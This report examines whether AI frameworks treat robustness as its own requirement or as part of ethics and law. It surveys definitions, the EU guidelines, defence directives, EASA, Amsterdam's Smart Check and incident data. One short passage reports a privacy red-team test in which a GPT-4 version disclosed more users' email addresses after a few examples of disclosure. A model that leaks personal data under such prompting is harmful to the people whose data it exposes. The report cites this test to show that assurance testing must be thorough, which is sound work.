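# Robustness in AI assurance: a separate requirement, or part of ethics and law?

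## What do reliability, robustness and intended purpose mean?

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements, both before release and during use. Frameworks for this work differ on where they place robustness, roughly a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions change. In some, it is a separate requirement alongside obeying the law and respecting ethical principles. In others, it is one of several ethical principles or legal duties.

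Some of the confusion comes from the word "robustness", which has several meanings. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the EU's AI Act, lists those used in computer vision alone: raw scores on unseen test images, performance in a new domain, performance on altered or corrupted images, and resistance to deliberate attack. A company whose model does well on only one of these can truthfully call it robust.

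### The basic terms

Most of the standard definitions come from two documents. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), and NIST, the US standards agency, borrowed much of it for *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST is now revising that framework. In July 2025 the White House asked it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, so the wording on reliability may well survive.

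*Intended purpose* is the use for which a provider supplies a system, including the context and conditions of that use. Camera software sold to count vehicles on a motorway has a different intended purpose from the same software sold to steer a car. Much of assurance depends on intended purpose. For example, NIST uses "validation" to mean confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application", so a system can be validated only for a particular use.

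Assurance also goes further than testing. A test yields an observation, for example that a model labelled 94% of a set of images correctly. Assurance requires someone to judge whether such observations are enough to support the conclusion a buyer or regulator wants to draw, and to state the limits of that judgment. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between a test and an audit in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*.

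*Accuracy* is the closeness of a system's results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. An accuracy figure is always measured on a particular set of test cases, so NIST wants each figure to come with a description of the test set, which should resemble the conditions of expected use. In development, one well-known medical model graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, as well as certified ophthalmologists did. In Thai clinics, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. This kind of problem is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use.

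ISO/IEC defines *reliability* as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". According to the notes to this definition, the interval may be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, but the unit should always be clear. The conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance. So a delivery robot might be reliable over 500 kilometres of dry pavement with weekly servicing, but we could not infer from that how it would perform on ice. Engineers of automated vehicles list the conditions a system is designed for in its operational design domain.

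A *safe* system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A system can be reliable but unsafe if it dependably does a dangerous job, or safe but unreliable, like a delivery robot that breaks down every day and stops at the kerb. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines safety more narrowly, as a limit on how bad the consequences are when an AI agent fails. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

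ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary defines a *robust* system as one that can keep performing at the same level "under a variety of circumstances". Performance here means how well the system does its task, not how fast it runs. ISO/IEC's earlier *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) used the phrase "under any circumstances", a standard no system could meet. As the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote point out in *Beyond generalization* (2023), every model's performance drops under some conditions, a result known from the "no free lunch" theorems. A system can meet the 2022 definition, but only because the wording is loose enough to let the seller choose the circumstances.

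### Robust in what respect, and to what?

Freiesleben and Grote begin from ordinary speech, in which "robust" describes a single thing, such as a coffee machine that generally works. This is enough for coffee machines, because everyone has a fair idea of what can go wrong, but it doesn't specify what to test. They therefore treat robustness as a relation between a *target*, which should stay stable, and a *modifier*, which changes. Robustness is the relative stability of the target under specified interventions on the modifier.

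Their running example is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The target could be the model's accuracy in the hospital, its prediction for one patient, or the explanation it gives a doctor for that prediction. The modifier could be a new X-ray machine, a different mix of patients, a different training run, or noise that an attacker adds to the image. Each pairing needs its own test, and a good result on one is no evidence about the others. A hospital told only that the model is "robust" does not know whether it can safely change X-ray machines.

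The choice of target, or "robustness of what", depends on the intended purpose. Tamponi and colleagues, who distinguish this from "robustness to what", compare a filter that selects videos suitable for children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter should almost never let a harmful video through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. The shop may accept false alarms as long as the system catches most thieves. Under some disturbance, either system could keep the same overall accuracy but make more of the errors that matter to its user.

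Two more things need stating before the claim is definite. One is the *domain*, the range of changes to the modifier that count. The other is the *tolerance*, the amount of change in the target that is still acceptable. Tolerance depends on the cost of errors. Freiesleben and Grote want less of it for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. With all four parts in place, they write the definition as

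$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\ T \mid do(M=m)\big) \le \alpha_T$$

Here $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D_M$ the domain and $\alpha_T$ the tolerance. The function $d_T$ measures the distance between the target as it normally is and the target after someone sets the modifier to $m$. In other words, no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance.

The *do* comes from the mathematics of causation, where it distinguishes making a change from observing one. Suppose a classifier does worse on photographs from foggy days. Those photographs probably also differ from the rest in season, traffic and daylight, any of which could explain the drop. Adding fog to a set of photographs and changing nothing else isolates the effect of the fog, though artificial fog may not look much like real fog.

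The words "for all" also mean that every change in the domain counts equally, however unlikely, so one bad case makes a robustness claim false. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its probability and can therefore give a reassuring estimate even if a rare scenario would be devastating. A robustness claim covers the worst case only within the domain somebody chose.

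The definition also leaves a gap that anyone using it for assurance needs to fill, because it compares performance with a starting point without requiring that starting point to be good. A classifier that labels 40% of images correctly in both clear air and fog is perfectly robust to fog, but too inaccurate to be useful. Freiesleben and Grote therefore say that analysing robustness is only meaningful for a model that already generalises well, meaning that it makes few errors on new data from the same source as its training data. Numerical scores can have the same gap. Rabanser and colleagues test agents by, for example, rewording the user's request from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", and divide the success rate under the disturbance by the success rate without it, capping the result at 1. An agent that falls from 95% to 85.5% scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 50% to 45%.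 The score is a fair measure of sensitivity to wording, but a bank deciding whether to let either agent close accounts also needs a minimum success rate. In assurance this minimum is the *acceptance criterion*, the measured level of performance a system must reach to pass.

### A complete claim about an image classifier

Take an invented roadside system that sorts photographs into cars, lorries, bicycles and empty road. "Our classifier is robust to bad weather" is not yet something anyone could check. Following the parts that Owotogbe and colleagues list for a robustness test, a checkable version would specify:

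- the system: version 2 of the classifier alone, without the cameras or the software that acts on its labels;
- the behaviour: giving each photograph the correct label;
- the acceptance criterion: at least 90% correct, against 95% in clear air, which is a tolerance of five percentage points;
- the disturbance: fog that cuts visibility to any distance down to 100 metres;
- the procedure: the same 10,000 photographs each time, with simulated fog of increasing density.

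Suppose the test gives these results.

| Visibility | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Clear air | 95% |
| 500 metres | 94% |
| 200 metres | 92% |
| 100 metres | 88% |

The average over the four rows is just above 92%, but the claim is false because accuracy at 100 metres is below the minimum. The provider can improve the model, or it can withdraw the claim for thick fog and promise 90% only down to 200 metres. The narrower claim fits the results, but it assumes that accuracy does not fall below 90% at untested distances, such as 300 metres.

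Even the narrower claim leaves out a good deal. If bicycles appear in 3% of the photographs, the classifier could miss every one of them at 200 metres and still reach 92%. A provider whose intended purpose includes protecting cyclists would need a separate minimum for bicycles. The results also do not show how the classifier would handle rain, snow, darkness or a sticker that somebody puts on a lorry to fool it, because evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to the others. The test covers only the model, so the claim could still hold if the camera lens misted up in the same fog and the whole system failed.

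### Inside the intended conditions, or outside them

Writers disagree about whether "robustness" concerns the conditions a system's makers designed for or departures from those conditions. Fog could be either, depending on the design, but the test would be the same.

Some writers use "robustness" for steady performance inside the intended conditions. The clearest example is raw scores on unseen test images. Freiesleben and Grote mostly reserve the word for changed conditions, but they also discuss "robustness" where training and deployment conditions are identical. In their survey of safety-critical engineering, Rabanser and colleagues include under robustness "stable performance across the full operational envelope", which is the range of conditions in which a machine is meant to work. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for use in audits, groups robustness with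 accuracy and consistency. It puts recovery and graceful degradation under a separate heading, operational resilience, on the grounds that checking whether a system performs correctly and checking whether it fails safely require different methods.

UK defence guidance defines these terms nearly the other way round. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a discussion tool for project teams made with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, is not itself policy. It defines reliability as consistent performance "within defined operational parameters" and robustness as coping with inputs and scenarios outside the intended design "without failing catastrophically". The behaviour that the Eticas taxonomy classes as resilience is therefore close to the core of robustness in this guidance. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* reproduces a 2010 engineering definition that also covers invalid inputs and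 stressful conditions, but is stricter because it requires the system to keep functioning correctly, not just avoid disaster.

NIST uses "robustness" to cover two requirements. A robust system performs as it should under expected uses, and it also behaves in ways that minimise potential harm to people if it is operating in an unexpected setting. It is reasonable to want both, but a system can meet either without the other.

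Where the difference matters, this report uses "reliability" for steady performance inside the intended conditions and "robustness" for coping outside them. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, divides the words in much the same way. It identifies reliability with accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training data, and turns to robustness once the distribution changes. Elsewhere, this report uses "robustness" in its broad sense of keeping specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways. What counts as acceptable can differ between conditions. If the provider of the roadside classifier lists fog with visibility down to 200 metres among its conditions of use, then 90% accuracy at 200 metres is a matter of reliability. At 50 metres the issue is robustness, and it might be acceptable for the classifier to give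 no label and alert an operator. It would not be acceptable for it to label the road empty, with high confidence, while a lorry is on it.

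## Where do existing frameworks place robustness?

Most AI frameworks mention robustness. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop report on safety-critical systems, lists it among seven principles on which organisations and countries are starting to agree, along with transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy and human oversight. But the agreement does not extend to how robustness relates to the other principles. The European guidelines, the best-known framework to give robustness its own heading, also count it as part of ethics.

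### How the European guidelines came to have three components

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions, and consumer and civil society organisations. The Commission asked them for non-binding ethics guidelines that developers could apply in practice. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for comment that December.

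In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components. The first was "ethical purpose", which meant respecting fundamental rights, applicable regulation, and core principles and values. The second was being "technically robust and reliable". The draft justified the second component in one sentence: "even with good intentions, a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". It therefore treated robustness as a matter of developers' competence, separate from their intentions, which fell under ethical purpose.

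More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft guidelines. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) reports that many of them complained that the draft conflated ethics and law in places. This was confusing at best, and at worst it looked like "ethics-washing", in which companies offer ethical promises as a substitute for binding rules. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she saw the drafting from the inside but also had some stake in defending the result.

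The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. One difficulty was that fundamental rights can be either moral entitlements of every human being or legal rights that a court will enforce. The task force clarified their status and separated the legal obligations from the ethical ones. As a result, the component that had covered both became two, and the final version says that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

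In Smuha's account, the argument over this three-way division was entirely about the boundary between law and ethics. Robustness already had its own component, and she reports no dispute about it. The drafting history explains why there are three components and not two, but it offers very little reason for keeping robustness separate beyond the sentence about technological mastery.

The group did broaden what robustness means. The draft treated it as purely technical, but the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), also asks developers to take account of the system's social environment. Smuha describes a similar change. Some commenters had objected that trust belongs between people, so it makes no sense to trust a machine. The group replied that "trustworthy AI" refers to the whole arrangement, including the people who build and run the system.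 For example, if the nurses on a ward have learned to ignore a monitor's alarms, the monitoring system is less trustworthy even if the software works.

The guidelines treat each of the three components as necessary but not sufficient. If the components conflict in practice, the group wrote, "society should endeavour to align them", but this does not settle which should take priority.

### The same guidelines also put robustness inside ethics

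The first chapter of the final guidelines sets out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The second chapter derives seven more concrete requirements from those principles, including "technical robustness and safety", which covers resilience to attack, a fallback plan, general safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. So the guidelines present robustness both as a requirement alongside ethics and as one derived from it.

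The December 2018 draft from the High-Level Expert Group on AI already derived its ten requirements, including robustness and safety, from rights, principles and values. The revision tied robustness more closely to ethics. The draft's principle of "do no harm" covered matters such as dignity, privacy, discrimination, vulnerable groups and the environment, but not technical robustness. In the final text of April 2019, the group renamed the principle "prevention of harm" and added that AI systems must be technically robust. It also called ethical and robust AI "closely intertwined".

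For most serious failures, it makes no difference which placement we use. Suppose a hospital tool recommends badly wrong drug doses for small children. The tool is not robust, and because the same errors can injure patients, it also breaches the ethical principle of prevention of harm.

The two placements can lead to different conclusions when a failure hurts nobody. The drafters pointed out that a system recommending songs does not raise the same sensitivities as one recommending critical medical treatment. Suppose the song recommender produces nonsense whenever a listener switches language. If robustness is a requirement in its own right, the developer must fix this before calling the system trustworthy. If robustness matters only because it prevents harm, there may be only an annoyance to fix. The guidelines support both readings.

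In practice, the seven requirements matter more than the three components because the assessment follows them. The group tried out an assessment list with volunteers from June to December 2019 and published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. Developers and deployers fill in the checklist themselves, and nobody outside the organisation has to see their answers. Robustness and safety is one of its seven headings, so there is no separate robustness assessment. The guidelines' one firm instruction is that a system should not go ahead in its current form if its makers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between the requirements, but the makers are responsible for applying this themselves.

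The group meant other measures to supplement the guidelines. In June 2019 it asked the EU to consider requiring traceability, auditability and checks before release for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The EU's AI Act has since made robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

### Reliability as an ethical principle in defence

Armed forces put reliability on their lists of ethical principles from the start. In 2020, the US Department of Defense became the first military in the world to adopt ethical principles for AI, according to *Responsible AI*, a web page from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The five principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "reliable", the department promises to give its AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and to test its safety, security and effectiveness "within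 those defined uses across their entire life-cycles".

The principle covers each system only within its defined uses. It applies throughout the system's life-cycle, because a good result before delivery does not show whether the system still works three years and several software updates later. The principle sets no level of performance, so each project has to choose its own acceptance criteria.

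NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for AI in 2021, and its wording on reliability is close to the American wording. AI must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing and assurance inside those use cases across the whole life cycle. But NATO asks for tests of "robustness" where the Americans ask for tests of "effectiveness", and it adds that the testing can go through NATO or national certification procedures. NATO's list also includes lawfulness, so law, ethics and reliability all appear as principles.

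The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a directive for defence projects that include AI, from personnel software to autonomous weapons. It places robustness under ethics and treats legal compliance separately. Its five ethical principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability, the last of which requires AI to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

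The Ministry therefore uses "reliability" in a broad sense that includes reliability in the narrow sense, robustness and security. The first two differ much as they do in the defence discussion tool quoted earlier, with robustness covering inputs outside the intended design. Security covers accidental data loss, hostile action, and the effects of connecting the AI to other systems. This makes robustness one part of one of five ethical principles.

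Despite this modest place, the requirements are demanding. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. Among other things, a project team must:

- define the operating context and explain it to operators and to whoever owns the risk;
- set performance targets for that context, and show that the AI meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure;
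- decide how the AI should respond to reasonably expected inputs outside its design, and demonstrate that it does so;
- test old behaviours as well as new ones after every update;
- monitor both the environment and the AI's performance once it is in use.

Suppose an airbase uses a camera system to warn it about small drones, and the system's makers never designed it for snow. When it first snows, whoever monitors the environment has to notice that the system is outside its approved conditions. The team should already have shown that the system does something safe then, such as alerting the guards that it cannot detect drones. If it reports an empty sky instead, the base must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

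Because reliability is an ethical principle here, these failures go through the ethics procedure. The team rates the ethical risk of each use of AI by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, after allowing for the safeguards in place. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, and severe or critical ones go to one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. The board of each major part of the Ministry must also sign a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor can check.

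The rules for stopping a project show the effect of treating robustness as part of ethics. NIST's 2023 framework recommends that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, for example when severe harm is already happening. The equivalent rule in JSP 936 is almost identical, but it refers to "ethical risks" and replaces "should" with "must". In British defence, a bad enough reliability failure is therefore officially an ethical failure, and work must stop.

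A drawback of this arrangement is that people expect to balance ethical principles against one another. The Ministry expects teams to do this in almost every project, and accepts that ethical risks may sometimes have to be traded off against military effectiveness. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it, as long as it assesses and manages the extra risk. The Ministry also described the directive as an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. So a minimum detection rate for the drone camera is less firm than the word "must" suggests. However, where an AI system affects safety, the team must also meet the defence standards for safe software and equipment.

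### What has happened to the defence principles since

The American position has changed the most. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the department now calls itself. The strategy does not mention or withdraw the 2020 principles, but Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it.

Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy lists "responsible AI" among the "blockers" to be eliminated. In the memo itself, responsible AI and the blockers appear in separate passages. The passage on responsible AI covers "ideological 'tuning'" of models and suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, and does not mention reliability. The list of blockers includes "test and evaluation and certification", the item that matters for robustness. Hegseth set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement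 not set by statute. He also asked for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Cutting duplicate paperwork, for example, could remove obstacles to testing without weakening the tests. But the 30-day target is hard to combine with the promise to test "across their entire life-cycles". Test results for one model are weak evidence about its replacement, so each new release would need its own tests within 30 days.

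In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the department was applying its responsible AI policy. The review used six tenets from a 2021 memo, which grew out of the ethical principles. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

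The review covered only ten of the more than 300 projects that the department is building, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But the answers on monitoring are a bad sign for a principle that is supposed to cover a system's whole life. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction.

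The office responsible for the policy was also understaffed, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A working council on the subject did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. This suggests that few people are checking systems against the principle itself, though it does not show that any particular system is unreliable, since military testers do their own work under other rules.

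NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and kept its six principles. Its data and AI review board has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI, which would give members a common way to show that they meet the principles.

In Britain, JSP 936 remains the reference point, and the practical guidance under it has grown. *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, describes a Defence AI Centre handbook that guides suppliers through gathering evidence, testing, deployment and monitoring. The handbook treats assurance as a repeated cycle and calls for documentation of the whole system as well as the model. When Whittaker wrote, the part on law, ethics and governance was still in development. It is odd that the engineering guidance came first, since reliability officially belongs to ethics, but a project team can use it without the rest.

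More change is likely. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to Ministry of Defence staff, the defence secretary and senior officials promised a new strategic approach to AI and further work on the legal and ethical framework. They also plan to work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore ways of rapidly evaluating "any model, from any supplier for any task". The Ministry had committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The letter urges staff to adopt AI faster, as the American memo does, but it keeps the condition that they apply it "responsibly and ethically".

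### NIST's base for the other characteristics

NIST's framework places robustness, along with accuracy, under "valid and reliable", one of its seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The other six cover safety; security together with resilience; accountability together with transparency; whether people can explain and interpret what the system does; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The framework has no heading for ethics or for law. NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows it as the base under the others, with "accountable and transparent" at the side because it relates to all the rest.

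The base matters partly because the other characteristics are of little use without it. A bank's clear explanation of why it refused a loan does not help the applicant much if the model is usually wrong. The base also matters because the evidence for the other characteristics comes from tests, and test results go out of date sooner when a model is unstable. If the bank measures how its model treats men and women and finds no difference, it can't assume that the result still holds once a change in interest rates has altered the model's behaviour.

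NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthy AI, but not sufficient. It describes systems that are accurate but opaque, or highly secure but unfair, as undesirable. It asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deployment, and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development, but it sets no pass mark. Each organisation decides how much risk it can tolerate. The framework is voluntary, so organisations can ignore even its advice to stop when risks are unacceptable.

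### EASA's separation of engineering from ethics

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and their equipment, issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The guidance divides trustworthiness into four blocks: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors, and safety risk mitigation. The last block deals with the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain what a model is doing.

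EASA places robustness mainly under AI assurance, in a part called learning assurance. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the result performs at a specified level with "sufficient generalisation and robustness guarantees". Aviation's usual method for software does not fit machine learning. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and back again, but a trained network that recognises runways has no particular lines of code for doing so. The Ministry of Defence describes the same loss of traceability in JSP 936. EASA therefore examines the data and the training instead. The applicant describes the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data represent them, trains the model, and then verifies its performance and stability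 on data kept separate from the training.

The ethics-based assessment is in a different block, trustworthiness analysis, next to the safety and security assessments. EASA based it on the Expert Group's seven requirements, which derive robustness from ethics, and adapted the assessment list to aviation. Technical robustness is on that list, but EASA sends applicants to the engineering blocks for it. The ethics-based assessment still covers questions such as whether users will rely on the system too much, whether the system creates unfair bias, how it affects the environment, and whether pilots or controllers will lose skills.

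EASA divides the assessment according to who is competent to judge which evidence, not because it considers robustness ethically unimportant. A specialist in human skills is not the right person to decide whether a data set covers enough kinds of fog, while someone who can decide that may know little about how controllers lose their skills. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which would give this approach more force than guidance has.

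### Who checks, and what failure means

Where a framework places robustness is a poor guide to how strictly anyone enforces it. The European guidelines make it a separate component, but a developer who fails the self-assessment can carry on. JSP 936 makes it only part of one ethical principle, yet a failure can take a system out of service. Enforcement depends on whether someone other than the developer sees the evidence and has the power to reject the system.

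| Framework | Place of robustness | Who assesses it | Evidence | What failing means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines, 2019 | A component of its own, and also one of seven requirements derived from ethics | The developer or deployer | Answers to a checklist | No formal consequence |
| US defence principles, 2020 | Part of reliability, one of five ethical principles | Project teams and military testers | Tests within defined uses, over the whole life cycle | No set penalty, but under the "governable" principle people must be able to switch the system off |
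| NATO principles, 2021 | Part of reliability, one of six principles of responsible use | Member states and NATO bodies | Tests within defined use cases, and certification where a procedure exists | Depends on the procedure; people must be able to switch the system off |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Part of reliability, one of five ethical principles | The project team, then officials at a level that rises with the ethical risk | Tests inside and outside the design conditions, monitoring, yearly statements | More senior approval, or withdrawal from use until a review |
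| NIST framework, 2023 | Part of "valid and reliable", the base for six other characteristics | The organisation that builds or uses the system | Tests, with documented limits on how far the results apply | NIST advises stopping if the risk is unacceptable |
| EASA guidance, 2024 | Part of learning assurance, separate from the ethics-based assessment | The applicant, then EASA | Records of data and training, and verification on separate data | EASA can withhold approval |

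## Why make robustness a separate requirement?

Supporters of a separate requirement argue that robustness is a different property from lawfulness or good intentions, that debates about AI ethics tend to overlook it, and that it needs its own evidence and people responsible for it throughout a system's life. The case has to rest on reasons like these, because giving robustness its own heading does not make anyone enforce it.

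### Passing one test and failing the other

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build an ethical AI system. The city wanted its Smart Check model to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city hired consultants, spoke to academics, audited the model for bias and asked a council of welfare recipients for feedback. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists privacy, human rights and ethics assessments.

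The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. From June to August 2023 it ran a pilot in which the model scored every incoming application. According to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the number of investigations mostly went up, and investigators were barely more likely than before to find a real problem. The model was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

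Smart Check is an imperfect example, because a biased model is also an ethical failure and completed assessments do not prove that a system is lawful. But the extra investigations would have been a failure even if the model had treated every group alike, and none of the ethical preparation prevented them.

Fraud is the opposite case, in which a system works well for a bad purpose. A review of 2025 incidents by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, includes a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person, that encouraged people to invest. If the imitation stays convincing in poor light and over a bad phone line, it is robust in Freiesleben and Grote's sense, and therefore more dangerous. Misuse of this kind is common. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify reports in the public AI Incident Database, attributes 57% of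 the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors. Most of these are frauds, scams or targeted manipulation.

The two tests are not completely independent, however. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, point out that a system that doesn't work is easier to challenge in court. Under US discrimination law, a tool that disadvantages one group must at least predict what its user says it predicts. Due process forbids arbitrary decisions, so a government agency's decisions are hard to defend if they are based on a broken model. A bad technical failure is therefore often evidence of a legal one, but a careful legal and ethical review gives little evidence of whether the system will work. A separate requirement is most useful before release, when there are no injured people or court cases to reveal the problem.

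Even if robustness is a separate requirement, ethical requirements such as fairness should also be tested for robustness. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city retrained it and the gap nearly disappeared. In the pilot, however, the retrained model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, so its fairness was not robust to a change in the data.

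Privacy can fail in the same way. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* illustrates this with published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put people's email addresses into the model's context and then tried to extract them. The model disclosed none when given no examples of a model disclosing an address, 51% after one example, and 84% after three. A privacy review that tested only the simplest request would have passed the model.

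### Do debates about AI ethics assume that systems work?

Raji and colleagues begin with people harmed by systems that did not work. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

To find out how such systems fail, the researchers started with a database of more than 800 cases, which journalists and others had helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology sold as AI or data-driven had caused the reported harm by failing. They then sorted the failures into four groups:

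- *Impossible tasks*, which no system could do. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer criminality from a person's face.
- *Engineering failures*, which come from how people design and build a system. Idaho based a formula for disability support on historical records, but its team had to throw out two-thirds of them because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense.
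- *Deployment failures*, which appear when a system meets conditions or users its makers did not plan for. Someone asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure, and its language model returned advice on what not to do.
- *Communication failures*, in which sellers misstate what a system can do. Amazon said police should set its face recognition service to 95% or 99% confidence, but it had promoted the service with settings of 80% or 85%.

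Only some of these are failures of robustness. A system meant to identify criminals from their faces does not work under any conditions, so it has no performance to keep stable. The paper therefore supports a requirement that systems work at all, and keep working, better than it supports a narrow requirement that they keep working when conditions change.

The paper mainly criticizes people who write about AI ethics for usually assuming that the systems work. It cites a survey of ethics guidelines in which few acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. Another example is audits of hiring tools, which concentrate on whether a tool selects different groups at similar rates and rarely mention whether it can identify good employees. A tool that picks applicants at random could therefore pass.

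Raji and colleagues think this assumption leads people to overlook ordinary remedies as well as harms. US consumer protection agencies can already act against misleading claims about a product, and buyers can sue when goods are unfit for their purpose. But when the paper came out, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States.

The complaint was fairer in 2022 than it is now. Even then, the researchers acknowledged that US medical device guidance and the draft EU AI Act addressed performance. NIST's 2023 framework made "valid and reliable" the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers report their models' scores on capability benchmarks, but few report scores for matters such as fairness. However, a good score on a general benchmark does not validate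 a model for a particular job.

### What newer incident records add

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Researchers disagree about how many AI incidents come from systems that fail. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to group 264,776 news reports, mostly in English and Chinese, into 54,386 incidents. The most common category was "lack of capability or robustness", at 19.78%, ahead of cyberattacks and weapons at 18.16% and fraud at 11.75%. These figures are rough because a model assigned the categories, and it scored only 0.58 out of 1 when the researchers compared its labels with those of experts.

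The MIT AI Risk Repository found a different trend in the AI Incident Database. Between 2021 and 2025, lack of capability or robustness accounted for a shrinking share of incidents, while the share involving fraud rose. The number of these failures may not have fallen, though. Total incidents grew by more than half in 2025, so a category with the same number of cases as the year before would have lost over a third of its share. The labels are also uncertain because a language model assigned them. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the best models came close to human reviewers on the detailed categories, but the trial covered only ten incidents.

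The growth of fraud weakens Raji and colleagues' 2022 argument that fears about highly capable AI, including its use to generate realistic false content, drew attention away from the more mundane danger of systems that don't work. By 2025, most of the incidents in the database involved people misusing AI, often with tools that worked well enough to deceive, and a robustness requirement doesn't address those incidents.

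On the other hand, news reports probably miss many technical failures. *Compound AI System Reliability* examined 150 incidents in products that combine several AI components, using public project records and anonymised company reports. Each incident had affected users or triggered an alert to engineers. Only 31 began in text generation. The others began in finding documents, calling outside tools, coordinating the steps or passing data between components. A company that tests only its language model would miss most of these failures, so the requirement has to cover the whole system. The sample cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose only incidents with a documented cause.

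Public databases seldom include that kind of detail. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes AI incident analysis as still at an early stage. To prevent the next failure, an organisation needs its own records of who decided what and when.

### What a separate requirement adds at each stage

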